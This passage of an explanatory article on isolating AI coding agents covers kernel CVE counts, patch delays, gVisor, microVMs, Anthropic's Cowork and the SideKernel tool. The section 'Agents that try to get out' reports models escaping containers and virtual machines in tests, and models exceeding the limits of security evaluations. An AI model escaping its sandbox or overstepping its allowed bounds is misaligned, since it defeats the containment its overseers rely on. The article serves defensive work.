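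Other figures make this total plausible. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, counted 2,308 in the first half of the year, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing*. That leaves about 3,670 for the next three months, roughly three times the earlier monthly rate. Canonical counted over 1,500 in September alone, according to CNews' *Ядро Linux в Ubuntu будет обновляться в 4 раза чаще* (2026).

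The figure of 5,976 overstates how many ways into Ana's laptop attackers gained. The kernel project has assigned its own CVE numbers since February 2024, and the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* describes the team that assigns them as "overly cautious". Almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable, and developers often can't tell when they fix it. The team therefore gives a number to any fix it identifies as a possible security issue, even if nobody has demonstrated an attack, though normally only after the fix is in a stable kernel. The documentation warns that many of the numbers won't matter to a given user, since any one machine runs only a small part of the kernel's code.

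In July, for example, the team published 432 CVE numbers in two days. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that administrators doubted they could review so many individually. But IlSoftware.it's *432 falle nel kernel Linux in 24 ore* explains that most of the fixes were already in released kernels, and that the team had only published the numbers together.

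The rise also doesn't show that new kernel code has become worse. The number of CVEs fixed per release has grown from around 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI models search the existing code, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*. Kroah-Hartman says Linux 5.15, released in 2021, introduced the most CVEs.

Opinions differ on how serious the flaws are. Phoronix, a Linux news site quoted by Slashdot, considers most of them low priority and notes that they are often in old or obscure drivers. By Canonical's figures, just under half of September's flaws were rated high severity and about 200 critical. Ana can't learn from either assessment whether a program in her sandbox can reach the flawed code.

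A kernel bug with no known exploit may also turn out to be exploitable later. In October 2026, OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel and found 948 ways for a local user to gain privileges and 219 information leaks, each with a working demonstration, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*. The search cost about $1.2 million in model output, or roughly $1,000 per flaw. Some of these attacks may need capabilities or hardware that a sandboxed test wouldn't have. Even so, the result weakens the argument that most kernel bugs are harmless because nobody has exploited them.

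The model also wrote a patch for each flaw, which maintainers still have to review. Early signs suggest that repairs can keep up. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that the kernel's BPF subsystem received more AI-written fixes than AI-written bug reports. Torvalds thought that most other subsystems hadn't reached that point.

### The delay before a fix reaches the laptop

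A kernel fix protects Ana only after her distribution ships it and she restarts the laptop. Kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-80521 on 6 August. Ubuntu still hadn't shipped the fix on 23 September, and by then Depthfirst had published a working exploit.

AI tools make this delay more dangerous because several people may find the same bug independently. According to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026), multiple researchers report such bugs to the kernel's security team, often on the same day. The team therefore handles the fixes in public and keeps only the exploit details private. This speeds up fixes, but attackers can study them before distributions ship them.

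A slide by Kroah-Hartman in *LLMs and the kernel security process* gives the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and −7 days in 2026. The negative number presumably means that attacks now tend to start before the fix is available. Canonical has responded by moving Ubuntu to weekly kernel updates, where ordinary updates used to come every four weeks and urgent ones every two. Ana benefits more from prompt updates than from trying to work out which of 5,976 entries apply to her.

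### gVisor: system calls answered in a separate program

gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, protects the host by keeping most system calls away from its kernel. When a test in a gVisor sandbox opens a file, this happens:

1. The test makes the usual system call, and gVisor intercepts it.
2. gVisor's own code, written in the language Go, works out which file the test means and whether the sandbox allows access.
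3. If gVisor needs something from the real system, it makes its own, more limited requests to the host kernel.
4. gVisor returns the result, and the test continues as if Linux had answered.

gVisor has its own code for processes, memory, files and network connections. A bug in Linux's handling of Unix sockets, for example, isn't necessarily in gVisor's version. Go also prevents many of the memory errors that are common in C, the kernel's main language.

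The remaining attack surface is gVisor's own code and the host calls it still makes. A package that exploits a bug in gVisor gains control of a process on the host, but a seccomp filter limits which system calls that process can make. To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in a part of the host kernel that the filter still lets the process reach. A supervisor like Sandlock's approves or performs only selected calls, so the sandboxed program reaches much more of the host kernel directly than it would under gVisor.

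The gVisor project keeps a public record of serious Linux kernel flaws and whether each would have worked against gVisor. By the project's own assessment, the design blocked 105 of 109, or 96%. The project chose flaws relevant to servers running many containers, drawing on security bulletins from a Google cloud service. The record is good evidence that gVisor shields the host from Linux bugs, but it isn't an independent test, and the percentage doesn't account for flaws in gVisor itself.

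### MicroVMs: a separate kernel for the untrusted code

A microVM runs `npm test` on its own small Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the tests' system calls. The processor and a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, keep the guest's memory separate from the host's.

In the bubblewrap sandbox, no file path leads to the SSH key, but the kernel that runs the tests can still read it from the disk. The guest kernel in a microVM can't, unless Ana shares the key's folder with it. A package that takes over the guest kernel controls everything in the virtual machine but still has to break out of it.

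To break out, the package has to attack something the guest can reach. On a Linux host, this includes KVM (the part of the host kernel that supports virtual machines) and the program that imitates hardware such as disks and network cards. The package can also attack any services that share folders or forward ports. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud, leaves less to attack because it imitates only a few simple devices. Amazon uses it to run customers' code, and Prasakis notes that the main commercial services for hosting agent sandboxes also rely on it.

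KVM has also had serious flaws. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* describes one that lets code inside a virtual machine read and change the host's memory, including that of other virtual machines. It affects only hosts with AMD processors. Until distributions shipped a fix, the advice was to turn off nested virtualisation, which lets one virtual machine run inside another. Ana doesn't need that feature to run tests, so she can leave it off.

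Ed Woodruff, a security engineer quoted by Cybernews, points out that one researcher alone has found four flaws in KVM. He still considers virtual machines the stronger barrier because he estimates that the whole Linux kernel contains orders of magnitude more vulnerabilities than KVM.

### Agents that try to get out

Leading models escaped some badly configured containers in the March 2026 benchmark in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, but they failed the kernel-level tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. In August, a preview version of GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped an ordinary virtual machine in a test by Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits, according to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*.

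There appear to be no published results from either test for newer models. The March result is already a poor guide to kernel attacks, given what GPT-5.6 Cyber found in OpenAI's October search.

The August result has made some experts more cautious about ordinary virtual machines. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) relays a warning that these machines have too much attack surface, since even a virtual display adds code that an agent can exploit. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) says Firecracker provides "some containment" and recommends minimal virtual machines and rapid updates.

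Researchers who test whether a model can escape a container need a second barrier in case it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, and the University of Oxford ran each container in the March benchmark inside a virtual machine. A model that took over the kernel shared by the containers would still be inside that virtual machine. The researchers published 18 of their test scenarios and a component for running evaluations in virtual machines with Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework, but kept a further set of tests private.

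The outer barrier also has to suit the model. A nested container was a sensible design for the models available in March, but a model like the one in the August test might attack the virtual machine too. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testing partners had seen models exceed the intended limits of cybersecurity evaluations. It attributed this to a combination of the test configurations, the controls and the models' growing abilities.

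### What stronger isolation costs

gVisor slows programs down because each intercepted system call takes a detour. This matters little for a long calculation but more for `npm install`, which opens thousands of files. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles most system calls itself, so the delays arise mainly when the program uses a device or a folder shared with the host. Each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel.

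Good measurements for coding agents are scarce. Sandlock's developers list start-up times for Firecracker and gVisor but tested neither. Anthropic compares its own products without giving figures. It says that the Claude Code sandbox adds little delay, while claude.ai has to start a container and Cowork has to boot a full virtual machine.

Compatibility is easier to check. gVisor has to reproduce Linux's behaviour, so a program that depends on a missing feature fails. A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, but the boundary between guest and host causes other problems. Prasakis tried five microVM sandboxes on a Mac:

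| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Notice inside the sandbox that a file changed on the Mac | None of the five could |
| Keep a file's permissions the same on both sides | Two of the five couldn't |
| Make a server in the sandbox reachable from the Mac without a restart | Three of the five couldn't |

The missing notifications would affect Ana if she edited code on the Mac while a test runner in the sandbox waited for changes. She would have to start the tests by hand or have the runner check the files at intervals.

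On a Mac, the guest also runs a different operating system. If `npm install` runs in a Linux guest, packages with compiled parts will be Linux versions and won't work when Ana later runs the tests on macOS. A Linux guest can't test native Mac apps. Seatbelt avoids both problems because it confines programs that run on the Mac itself.

### claude.ai and Claude Cowork

Anthropic chose different designs for its chat service, claude.ai, and for Cowork because they run code in different places.

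In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for the session, and the code can't reach anything on the user's computer. The sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from one another. Malicious code that broke out could threaten many people's data, which justifies stronger isolation than a shared kernel provides. But claude.ai is less useful for work like Ana's, because the agent can't use her project folder or tools.

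Cowork runs on the user's computer and needs access to real files. Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it wanted a fixed boundary instead of approval prompts. Cowork therefore uses a virtual machine, through Apple's virtualisation software on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, outside the virtual machine. Shared folders can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete files.

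At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. No component outside it could run a command unprotected, unlike in Claude Code, where an approval prompt can allow this. But Cowork couldn't respond if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. It judged the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and the network.

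Local tool servers also moved outside the virtual machine, partly because some have to work with programs on the host, such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs, so a company that relies on the virtual machine for protection also has to decide which of these tools its staff may use.

Cowork's virtual machine also hides its processes from the endpoint detection programs that many companies install to monitor each computer for signs of an attack. The whole virtual machine appears to these programs as one process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A malicious package in Ana's bubblewrap sandbox would be easier to detect, because its processes are visible from outside the sandbox.

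### SideKernel and the people who run no sandbox

SideKernel is Prasakis's attempt to make a microVM convenient enough for everyday programming on a Mac. Typing `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a new microVM with that folder shared and Claude Code installed. The microVM runs a small Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project, and a program on the Mac controls the microVM through Apple's virtualisation framework.

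Several features target the inconveniences that make people avoid sandboxes:

- If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it can request a copy, and the user approves the request outside the microVM.
- A server that starts in the microVM automatically becomes reachable on the Mac.
- A proxy on the Mac adds the Claude credentials to requests, so the agent can work without holding them, apart from the first login.
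- The `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions.

Prasakis accepts some risks for this convenience. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared project, and malicious code can open a server port on the Mac without approval. A switch can cut off the network, but it can't allow a chosen list of domains, and it always leaves Anthropic's address open because Claude needs it. Files left Cowork through that same address.

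SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of Prasakis's 23 tests, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel did better than Docker Sandboxes at sharing files (8 of 9 tests against 6) and worse at networking (3 of 5 against 5). The tests check whether a feature exists, not how fast or secure it is. Prasakis also chose the tests and ran them on his own product, though he set the pass criteria in advance. SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review, so the case for its security rests on its architecture.

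His survey suggests that lack of interest is a bigger obstacle than missing features. Of the 68 people who used coding agents, 26 currently ran them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 never had. Those 35 could give several reasons: 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and only 4 had found it too difficult.

Seven of the 35 answered that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so at least some of them seem to have thought the question was about separate tools, and fewer than 35 people probably ran agents without any protection. Counting all seven as sandboxed would raise the sandboxed share from 38% to 49%. But a third of the respondents worked in security, and Prasakis expects the share among ordinary users to be much lower.

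### Are containers still a security boundary?

Depthfirst argues that "Containers are no longer a security boundary", because AI has made kernel exploits quick and cheap to produce while distributions are slow to deliver fixes. It advises moving untrusted code to microVMs such as Firecracker or Kata Containers. The same reasoning applies to bubblewrap and Landlock. Depthfirst and XBOW both sell AI security products, so they benefit when customers worry about undiscovered flaws, and Edera benefits if customers stop trusting ordinary containers. The reported flaws are still real, since kernel developers had to fix them.

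The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments for programmers and AI agents, instead blames poorly constructed sandboxes. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, he argues that OpenAI's July incident would have gone very differently with a proper configuration. He supports a public rating scheme that scores sandboxes from 0 to 4 on each of seven kinds of protection. Limits enforced by the kernel, such as namespaces and Landlock, score 3, and a microVM scores 4. The scheme's ratings of 26 products are based mostly on documentation rather than tests.

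Experience partly supports him. The weak point in Cowork was Anthropic's own proxy, and supplyhub could steal SSH keys without exploiting a kernel flaw. In the March benchmark, every successful escape relied on a known misconfiguration or a published vulnerability.

But past losses are a weak guide to what attackers will do once the easier routes are closed. An attacker has no reason to exploit the kernel while a readable key and an open network connection are available. A well-configured sandbox removes both, which leaves the kernel as the next target, and OpenAI's search suggests that finding a kernel flaw now takes few resources.

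For Ana, configuration therefore comes first and a separate kernel second. On a familiar project, an up-to-date laptop with strict file and network rules handles the most likely attacks. If she lets an agent work unattended on a stranger's code, a microVM is worth the inconvenience, but it needs the same rules. A microVM that shares her whole home directory and has open network access would let a package steal her SSH key without any exploit.
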